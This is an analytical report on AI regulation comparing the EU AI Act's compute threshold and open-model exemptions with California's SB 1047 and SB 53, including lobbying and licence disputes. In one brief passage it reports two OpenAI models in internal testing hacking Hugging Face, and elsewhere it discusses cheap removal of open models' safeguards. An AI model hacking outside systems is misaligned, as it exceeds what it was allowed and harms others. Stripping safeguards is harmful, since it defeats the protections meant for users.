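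A capability test may take longer to introduce than a new compute threshold. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Without agreed tests, a company and the Commission could easily disagree about whether a model was capable enough to be covered, and the company would risk a fine.

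An increase could still affect older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released in the EU before August 2025 into compliance. Llama 3.1 405B, one of these models, is above the current threshold but would be below the one Microsoft proposed. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 before that deadline, Meta might never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for Llama 3.1 405B.

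## Exemptions for open models in Brussels and Sacramento

The 10^26 threshold that Microsoft wanted in the EU would exempt Llama 3.1 405B but not a much larger successor, while an exemption for open-weight models would cover both. A company that publishes its models could therefore benefit more from such an exemption than from any likely change to the threshold.

Some duties are also much harder for open-weight developers to meet. A company that runs a closed model on its servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or replace a faulty version. Once Meta has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot see what they do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make developers recall a model from the market. If ordered to recall a model, Meta could take down its download page, but it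 could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

### What open-source groups and Mistral wanted in 2023

Parliament's June 2023 draft exempted open-source AI components supplied outside a commercial transaction, but not foundation models. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained about this "one size fits all" approach in its paper *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*.

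GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three smaller groups made a more detailed case in July, in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. By their count, several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model. They identified four duties that volunteer projects could not realistically meet:

- run a quality management system, which needs a definite product and staff who know the law;
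- involve independent experts, if this meant hiring outside auditors;
- log the resources used in training, which only the owner of the computing cluster can measure accurately;
- keep documentation for ten years, although a volunteer project may have no organisation to keep it.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes language models, had itself been such a project for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

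The groups asked for a partial exemption. They accepted documentation, data governance and risk assessment duties for all foundation models in use, but wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed some threshold. Their case was stronger than most of the industry's because they explained which duties did not work and why.

During the deadlock that autumn, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, proposed a narrower exemption that would have excluded Meta. A small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply to have certain duties waived.

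The groups may have had some influence on the tiers. In October the Commission suggested basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for some. Open Future, a signatory of the July paper, noted in *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) that this resembled its own proposal. However, resemblance is weak evidence of influence, and others were proposing tiers too.

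Mistral, which was publishing its models' weights at the time, went further than an exemption for open models and asked for rules that would spare all models, open or closed. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Arthur Mensch wrote in November 2023, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. But someone who writes malware in C has to know how the malware should work, whereas a capable model may be able to supply that knowledge.

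After the Act was agreed, Mensch also told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." This is hard to defend as a general claim because it would have to hold for every future model, however capable.

Meta sent EU governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The requests the group describes concern copyright and environmental reporting, and would have helped developers of closed models just as much. Meta may also have asked for an open-source exemption, but the group does not mention one.

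### What open models got

In December, TechCrunch reviewed a leaked compromise and reported that negotiators were offering open models a partial exemption, although Mistral had sought a total one, according to a copy of the article on AIPressRoom. VentureBeat, however, called the exemption "broad" and concluded that Mistral's lobbying seemed to have succeeded.

The EU's exemption for open models is quite narrow. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of qualifying open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing information for firms that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus left these rules in place.

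Trinity Large, the open model from the start of this report, is well below the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which required 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. That is below the threshold, but the model's licence fails the Commission's test.

| | Trinity Large, if under an Apache licence | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
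|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Technical documentation | Waived | Required | Required |
| Information for firms building on the model | Waived | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Systemic-risk duties | None | None | Required |

If Meta switched both of its models to an Apache licence, only the smaller one would gain the exemption. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the training-compute threshold, so it would not qualify under any licence.

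The waived duties are also the easiest for an open project to meet. The July 2023 coalition had accepted documentation as part of its baseline and wrote that every successful open-source project needs it. Compliance would also cost companies little, at roughly 1% of total development costs for models less powerful than GPT-4, according to an estimate in Verfassungsblog (2023). The exemption probably helps volunteers most, since they may have no one to answer requests from the authorities.

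Lawmakers kept the duties on copyright and training content because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains. They also had good reason to give no relief above the threshold, since a developer that finds a dangerous capability before release can still hold the model back. Recital 112, in the copy published by the German consultancy DATUREX, says developers planning an open release should notify the Commission early because safety measures may be harder to carry out after release.

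The Act deals less well with changes made to a model after release. A company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it once the modification uses a third of the compute used to train the original, but removing its safeguards takes far less. The original developer has to assess this risk before publishing the weights, because it cannot correct the modified copies later.

### Which licences count as open

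The exemption made the definition of "open source" a legal question. Llama's licence requires some very large companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Meta, which nonetheless called the models open source. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to rule out models with such restrictions. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (Open Source Initiative, 2025), had signatories from left and right, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

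Microsoft took the same side two months later. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it told the German economy ministry that the widely used MIT and Apache licences met the Act's definition, but that Llama 4's licence and RAIL licences did not. RAIL licences let anyone use a model but forbid certain harmful uses.

Microsoft also asked that "monetisation" cover only revenue from uses outside the open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103*, developers lose the exemption if they charge for a model or "otherwise" monetise it, including through technical support or a software platform. Read literally, this could exclude a developer that gives its model away and sells help with installing it. Under Microsoft's definition, developers could charge for hosting, fine-tuning and adaptation without losing the exemption, as long as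 the licence allowed these services.

The Commission published its answer in July 2025:

| | Microsoft's request | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Licences such as MIT and Apache | Qualify | Meet the stated criteria |
| Extra terms for companies with many users, as in Llama's licence | Disqualify | Disqualify |
| Bans on harmful uses, as in RAIL licences | Disqualify | Allowed if proportionate to a significant risk |
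| Optional paid services | Not monetisation | Not monetisation |
| Model available only on a paid or ad-funded platform | Not addressed | Monetisation |

The Commission's guidelines gave Microsoft most of what it wanted. Developers can sell a premium version with advanced features, provided that the open model stays free and usable without it. The guidelines are stricter than the AI Act's recital on personal data. The recital lets developers use such data to improve the security, compatibility or interoperability of their software, but the guidelines mention only security.

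The main disagreement is over licences that ban harmful uses. The July 2023 coalition had presented BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,200 researchers, as an example of open development. But BLOOM's RAIL licence bans harmful uses, so the model would not count as open source under Microsoft's definition. The Commission's approach seems better here, since it would be odd for a safety law to penalise a developer for forbidding dangerous uses. However, a ban in a licence does little to stop a criminal, and the developer usually cannot tell when someone has broken it.

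Each company's position suited its business. Microsoft publishes its own Phi models under the MIT licence and sells hosted access to other companies' open models, so a strict licence test and a loose monetisation test would not hurt its business. Meta's restriction keeps its largest competitors from using Llama without permission.

Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, discusses a theory that Meta called Llama open source because of the EU AI Act's special rules for open-source models. The rules give Meta some reason to use the label for its smaller models, but the duties they waive are minor for a company of its size, and the label is also good marketing.

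There is a reasonable case for Meta's licence, since a small start-up can use Llama almost as freely as a model under an Apache licence. The Act's aims of research and innovation do not depend on whether Google can use it too. But lawmakers required a licence that lets people use the model freely, and a company that wants the legal benefit can drop its restriction on who may use it.

The members of Parliament also complained that companies withheld information about their training data, which made it hard for small firms to check a model for bias or copyright problems. The Commission did not make disclosing this information a condition of the exemption. A developer can qualify by publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, with only the summary of training content that all developers must provide.

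The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* acknowledges that it is not binding. Meta could ask the EU's Court of Justice for a different reading of the law, but the Commission will use its own reading when it enforces the law.

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer cannot reach

California's SB 1047 had no exemption for open models. Meta, the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, and Meta complained specifically that it imposed unrealistic obligations on open models.

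The academics who opposed the bill had a different interest, because universities cannot afford to train a model with 10^26 operations and depend on companies to publish one. Fei-Fei Li and others feared that companies would stop publishing such models, and that researchers could then study the best ones only through whatever access the developer allowed.

Their most concrete objection was to the shutdown duty. A developer cannot switch off a model on somebody else's computer, and the first version of the bill could be read as requiring this. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. Li attacked the "kill switch" in August 2024, after this change.

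Wiener's compute and cost limits for fine-tuning would also have passed responsibility for heavily modified versions to the companies that made them.

These changes did not satisfy the opponents, because developers could still have been taken to court over what others did with their open models. Suppose Meta had trained a model covered by the final bill and published its weights, and a criminal group had spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards and used the model to attack a city's water supply. Meta would not have had to shut down the group's copy. But the fine-tuning would have cost far too little to transfer responsibility to the group, so a court could still have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care before it released the model.

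Opponents considered this unfair because the harm would come from a change that Meta had not made and could not prevent. It also put open developers at a disadvantage, because a company with a closed model could release it cautiously, watch how people used it and tighten its safeguards, whereas Meta would have had to get everything right before release. Its lawyers might well have advised against publishing the weights at all.

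If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, a developer can foresee that somebody will, so testing the model without its safeguards before publishing it is a reasonable precaution. A higher cost limit for fine-tuning would have left open developers responsible for more versions of their models. A lower one would have helped them but moved duties onto small companies and hobbyists. Any limit low enough to cover a criminal group would also have covered thousands of harmless users.

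Wiener could have required more of open developers before release and less afterwards. The narrower shutdown duty was a step in this direction. He could also have exempted developers from penalties over later modifications if they had tested for them properly and published the results. That would have addressed much of Meta's objection, but not that of Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted no liability for model developers.

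### Open weights under SB 53

SB 53 has no exemption for open models either. A developer that trains an open-weight model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish the same framework and reports as the developer of a closed one. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the report is due by the time the weights are released.

An exemption for open models mattered much less in SB 53, because Wiener had dropped the shutdown duty and most other duties that depend on a developer keeping control of its model. The law requires developers to describe how they secure model weights, but only those they haven't released. This may help explain why Meta welcomed the law.

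Trade associations asked Wiener to protect developers when unrelated companies modify their models, but he did not add this protection. The omission has limited effect because SB 53 mainly penalises developers for their own failures, not for other people's misuse of their models.

The law's weak point for open models is incident reporting. A company with a closed model can find misuse in its own records, but the developer of an open model may learn of it from the news or not at all. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so the state may get little early warning about the models that are hardest to control.

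### The July 2026 letter and the case for openness

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on American policymakers to support open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign. The final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

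Microsoft and Meta could sign the same letter because it avoids their dispute over licences. It concerns "open weight" models, which it defines as those anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. It does not address which licences count as open source or mention compute thresholds. The signatories asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, as well as shared datasets and evaluation tools, and opposed "premature restrictions on open models".

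They also conceded the main opposing argument, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still believed the benefits outweighed this risk.

The evidence is strongest for research and scrutiny. The July 2023 coalition gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into flattering portraits but produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, so a reporter found the images that encouraged this behaviour. EleutherAI has published 16 language models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 intermediate versions of each, so researchers can study how a model comes to memorise text or acquire a bias.

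These examples depend on open data as well as open weights, and Meta does not publish Llama's training data. They also involve fairly small models. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 4% of the EU threshold. Most of the research that the coalition wanted to protect could therefore continue without any exemption for the largest models.

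The argument from competition applies more directly to large models. A company that downloads one can adapt it for a small fraction of what it cost to train, keep its data on its own servers and switch cloud providers. If only a few companies offered the best models, their customers would have less choice and probably pay more. Any rule that discourages open releases has this drawback, and the EU's exemption does nothing to reduce it for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

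On security, the signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent testers find more faults than one company does. They compared this with open-source software. But users of a faulty program have good reason to install a fix, while a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. A developer can also give defenders early access to a model without publishing it, although the developer then decides who counts as a defender.

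The signatories were right that closed models are not safe by default. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face that month were still in internal testing. But OpenAI could shut them down, which would have been impossible if thousands of people already had copies.

This difference justifies requiring open and closed developers to run the same tests before release, and arguably requiring stricter ones from open developers, but not requiring open developers to monitor or recall copies they cannot reach. The EU's decision not to exempt open models above the threshold is sound for testing, but the Commission will have to decide what it can reasonably expect of Meta once a model is public.

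## Why the threshold survived in the AI Act and fell with SB 1047

On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 EU countries approved the AI Act, including a compute threshold that France, Germany and Italy had opposed. Almost eight months later, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although both houses of California's legislature had passed it by large majorities. Opponents used many of the same arguments in both places, so those arguments alone cannot explain the different results.

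At least six differences between the two cases might explain their different outcomes. SB 53 helps test these explanations, because Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it had the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Possible explanation | AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the final text | Four or more governments together | The governor alone | The governor alone |
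| What the threshold did | Reserved the heavier duties for some models | Helped decide whether the bill applied at all | Decided whether developers had any duties |
| Position of local AI companies | Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold | The largest companies close to it | The largest companies closer still, or above it |
| Liability and other duties | Testing and risk reduction, with fines | Reasonable care, audits and a shutdown duty, with liability | Publishing and following a safety plan |
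| Developer can rebut its classification | Yes | No | No |
| Part of a much larger law | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Approved | Vetoed | Signed |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and the best single explanation is that SB 53 imposed lighter duties, which was the only clear difference between the bills. The compute figure cannot explain his different decisions because it was the same in both.

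### Who could stop the law

The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* states that at least four governments are needed to block a law, so France, Germany and Italy could not have stopped the AI Act by themselves, however large their combined population. In California, Governor Newsom could veto SB 1047 without anyone else's vote.

Legislative procedure clearly mattered. Without the governor's veto, SB 1047 would have become law in September 2024. If the AI Act had needed unanimous approval from member governments, France could have withheld its approval until the others changed the rules for models.

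But France came closer to blocking the Act than the voting rules suggest. EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), written by digital rights campaigners two days before the vote, reports that France and Germany had spent the previous weeks trying to assemble a blocking minority. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* lists France, Germany, Italy and Austria as having reservations. Those four governments could have blocked the Act if they had all voted against it. The voting rules made a block harder, but the Act passed because its opponents dropped their opposition.

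The two procedures also gave opponents different chances to bargain. EU governments stated their objections during the negotiations, when the other side could still offer concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the French, German and Italian front "largely successful" because the December deal weakened many of the duties Parliament had wanted. Newsom received a finished bill that he could only accept or reject. He had hundreds of other bills to decide on, as the legislature had passed 991 in the final days of its session, according to LAist.

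Governor Newsom's veto power let him stop SB 1047 on his own, but it doesn't explain why he did, because he had the same power over SB 53 and signed it.

### What would have happened without a threshold

Companies find a threshold more attractive when the alternative is a law that covers everyone. In Brussels, the threshold was a middle option between Parliament's proposed duties for all foundation models and the self-regulation the three governments favored. In California, the alternative to SB 1047 was no comparable law, so companies did not risk a worse outcome by defeating it.

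This difference does not seem to have decided the outcome, because the threshold did not win over the opponents in Brussels. Google and the three governments rejected a two-tier system in the autumn of 2023, and France kept resisting after the December deal. The difference better explains the positions of Spain and the Commission, which wanted something that both Parliament and the governments could accept. SB 53 is also evidence against this explanation, because Newsom signed it even though its threshold did not narrow a wider set of duties either.

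The size of the AI Act better explains the governments' final vote. By February 2024, a government that disliked the compute threshold could reject it only by rejecting the whole Act, including the rules for high-risk systems that the EU had negotiated for almost three years. EDRi thought the Act protected human rights poorly, but still warned that rejecting it would also eliminate its transparency rules and its requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights. EDRi expected the European elections that year to produce a more right-wing Parliament, which might split up the Act and weaken or abandon the rules for general-purpose AI.

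The elections also created a deadline. Agence Europe reported that Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, had urged negotiators in November to finish before the EU's mandate ended in 2024. Because delay would have helped the Act's opponents, its supporters had good reason to accept an imperfect compromise. SB 1047 had no such deadline, and Wiener introduced another bill the following year.

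A large law also gives governments more to object to. According to EDRi, France wanted less oversight of its police and migration authorities. An EU diplomat told Insurance Journal (2024) that France's conditions for approving the law included protection for business secrets and less paperwork for high-risk systems. French resistance in January was therefore only partly about models, and even less of it can have been about the compute threshold.

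The wish to finish the Act best explains why all 27 governments approved it. It is a weaker explanation for why the negotiators had put a compute threshold in the text two months earlier, because they could have finished the Act with a different test. SB 53 became law on its own, so a threshold can survive without being part of a larger package.

### Whether local companies were above the threshold

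The EU threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but not Mistral's or Aleph Alpha's models. California's threshold was close to the compute used to train the largest models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, which were among the state's most valuable companies. If governments protect local companies, that would explain why European governments accepted a threshold while California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

The explanation has two weaknesses in the EU's case. France continued to oppose the Act after negotiators had agreed on a threshold that spared Mistral, its leading AI company. French officials may have expected Mistral's next models to cross the threshold, which was reasonable given how quickly the company was growing. Italy's opposition is harder to explain because the country had no leading AI start-up to protect. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at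 risk?* attributes the sudden opposition of Germany, France and Italy in November 2023 to pressure from "national AI companies", but something else must have influenced the Italian government.

The explanation fits California less well. In 2024, no known model met SB 1047's conditions, but at the growth rate Andreessen Horowitz cited, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 operations by July 2025. SB 53 was therefore likely to affect the state's largest developers sooner after its signing than SB 1047 would have. If Newsom had decided by whether these companies were above the threshold, he should have had more reason to veto SB 53. He may still have been protecting them in both years, since SB 53 would cost them much less. In that case, the duties each bill imposed mattered more to him than which companies were above the threshold.

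On 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, report that the economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral. Within weeks of the request, Epoch AI's estimates put one of Mistral's main models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

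The French document that made the request also proposed extending the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology companies, to the whole AI supply chain. France wanted lighter rules for models like Mistral's and heavier ones for dominant companies, most of them American, as one would expect from a government protecting its own industry. The request might also have been part of what the Carnegie Endowment described as a "deregulatory pivot" in the EU in 2025, but a government that only wanted less regulation would not have proposed extending the Digital Markets Act. The document also called for a "legislative pause", which is hard to reconcile with that proposal.

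Germany fits this pattern less well. By July 2025 it also wanted a higher threshold, although no German company was known to have a model above the existing one. A general wish to reduce regulation explains its position better, especially as Germany soon asked to delay the rules for high-risk systems too. Local companies' interests therefore help explain what France did, but they are a poor general explanation for governments' views on the threshold.

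### Liability and the chance to rebut

Liability was one of the most common objections to SB 1047, and SB 53 had no comparable duty of care. Liability therefore explains the different outcomes of the two California bills well. The AI Act also has severe penalties, however, so liability is a weaker explanation for why California and the EU differed. For a model that cost $139 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $14 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

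The AI Act's penalties were larger than SB 1047's, so the size of the penalties doesn't explain why the threshold survived in the EU and fell in California. Two other differences may have made the EU's penalties easier to accept. They began only in August 2026, two and a half years after the governments' vote, so companies had time to prepare and to lobby over the details. They were also easier to plan for, because a regulator would judge whether a developer had followed a code of practice, while in California a court might have had to decide after a disaster whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

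There is no direct evidence that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of liability. He did not mention it in his veto letter, and objected more broadly to "stringent standards" for large models. SB 53 left out several of SB 1047's other burdens, including the audits, along with the duty of care. It is therefore safer to conclude that Newsom preferred lighter duties than that liability decided the veto.

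The developer's chance to rebut its classification probably mattered least. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. That should make the threshold less threatening, but the draft of 28 November 2023 already included the idea of a presumption, and France was still resisting two months later. SB 1047 originally had a similar exemption, which had not won over the California Chamber of Commerce before an Assembly committee removed it. SB 53 has no way to rebut the threshold.

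### What else had changed by 2025

Newsom had more political protection when he signed SB 53. Wiener had promised to follow the work of Newsom's expert group closely and later revised the bill to better fit the group's recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53*. Newsom could therefore present the law as the result of his own process. One of the bill's sponsors also presented it that way in the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), which also stressed the bill's support from both parties.

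The industry also opposed SB 53 less loudly than it had SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as "target No. 1" for Silicon Valley lobbyists in 2024. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, put SB 53's chance of becoming law by the end of September at about 75%. Companies were still lobbying against parts of SB 53, and San Francisco Public Press reports that industry representatives descended on the Capitol in the last weeks before the vote.

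Large technology companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million on influencing California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters. This total covers many subjects besides SB 53, but it makes a drop in spending an unlikely reason for the bill's success. The companies seem to have concentrated on weakening SB 53, which also made it easier for Newsom to sign.

Federal policy had also changed. In 2024, OpenAI could cite Biden's executive order as a reason to leave AI regulation to the federal government. That argument was much weaker after Trump revoked the order.

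These changes make it impossible to say exactly how much the lighter duties contributed, but they are not evidence that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of its threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that a lower threshold would only have made a veto more likely, despite what Newsom wrote about small models. A higher threshold would have strengthened Newsom's stated objection, because the bill would have covered even fewer models. No other threshold would have addressed both that objection and the industry's complaints.

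SB 53 is evidence that Newsom did not object to the 10^26 threshold in itself. He may still have found it acceptable for requiring a published safety plan but not for SB 1047's audits and duty of care.

### How little these cases can prove

The AI Act and SB 1047 differed in all six respects in the table, and each difference might have helped the AI Act and hurt SB 1047, so comparing the two cannot show which differences mattered. If each one is a simple yes or no, there are 64 possible combinations, and these two cases cover only two of them. SB 53 adds at most one more, and it is not independent, because Wiener wrote it in response to the veto of SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but they partly copied California's, so their laws add little evidence.

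The causes may also have worked together. Newsom disliked SB 1047 and could veto it on his own, while any one of the EU's 27 governments would have had much less power to stop a law it disliked.

*Empires of Exceptionalism*, a comparison of the AI Act and SB 1047 by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that the two measures addressed different failures and justified regulation in different ways. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, while the AI Act also covered uses such as biased recruitment software and police facial recognition. Support for the AI Act was therefore not necessarily support for its rules on the largest models. The paper also illustrates the danger of drawing conclusions from a single veto. It called the debate's move to the federal level "inevitable", but the next important law on frontier models was Californian.

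### What research on business influence has found

Few larger studies deal with the outcome of AI laws. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) examines what companies and other organisations wanted before the Commission drafted the AI Act. It uses 505 responses to a 2020 public consultation, in which organisations rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement from 1 to 5, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules.

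Businesses gave these requirements an average score of 4.18 after statistical adjustment, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses wanted laxer rules than the others but still considered binding requirements important. This fits the later disputes, in which several companies accepted some regulation and fought over its form. Technology companies scored slightly lower than other businesses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

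The study also supports part of the explanation based on local companies. The predicted score for businesses fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to about 4.1 in those with the strongest, and the gap between businesses and other organisations widened. French and German companies might therefore push harder for lenient rules than companies in countries with little AI industry. But the effect is modest on a five-point scale, and the consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT, with no questions that mentioned compute. Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations wanted and leave open whether this influenced governments.

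*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of influence in 100 news articles and sorted them into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and officials moving to companies. The most common argument used to justify such influence was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles.

Their figures depend heavily on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by systematic search. The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they did not initially agree on a single mechanism, though they later settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

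The systematic search covered the final negotiations on the AI Act, but its other periods were April to June 2024 and January to March 2025. It missed Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53, so it cannot be used to compare influence in the EU and California.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines an earlier stage of lawmaking. It groups statements from about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings into themes to find widely shared ideas about AI, particularly ones that industry had shaped. This method can show how companies influence politicians' understanding of a problem. But Congress passed no law on frontier models after the hearings, so the effects of that influence can't be traced in a final text.

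A closer test would compare what every organisation wanted before each draft of the AI Act and the Californian bills with what the next draft contained. Political scientists have used this approach, called measuring "preference attainment", to study lobbying on EU environmental law. It would cover organisations that lobbied quietly or lost, which news reports tend to neglect. It would still count luck as success, though. For example, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted binding rules for foundation models and got them, but Parliament had already been demanding such rules.
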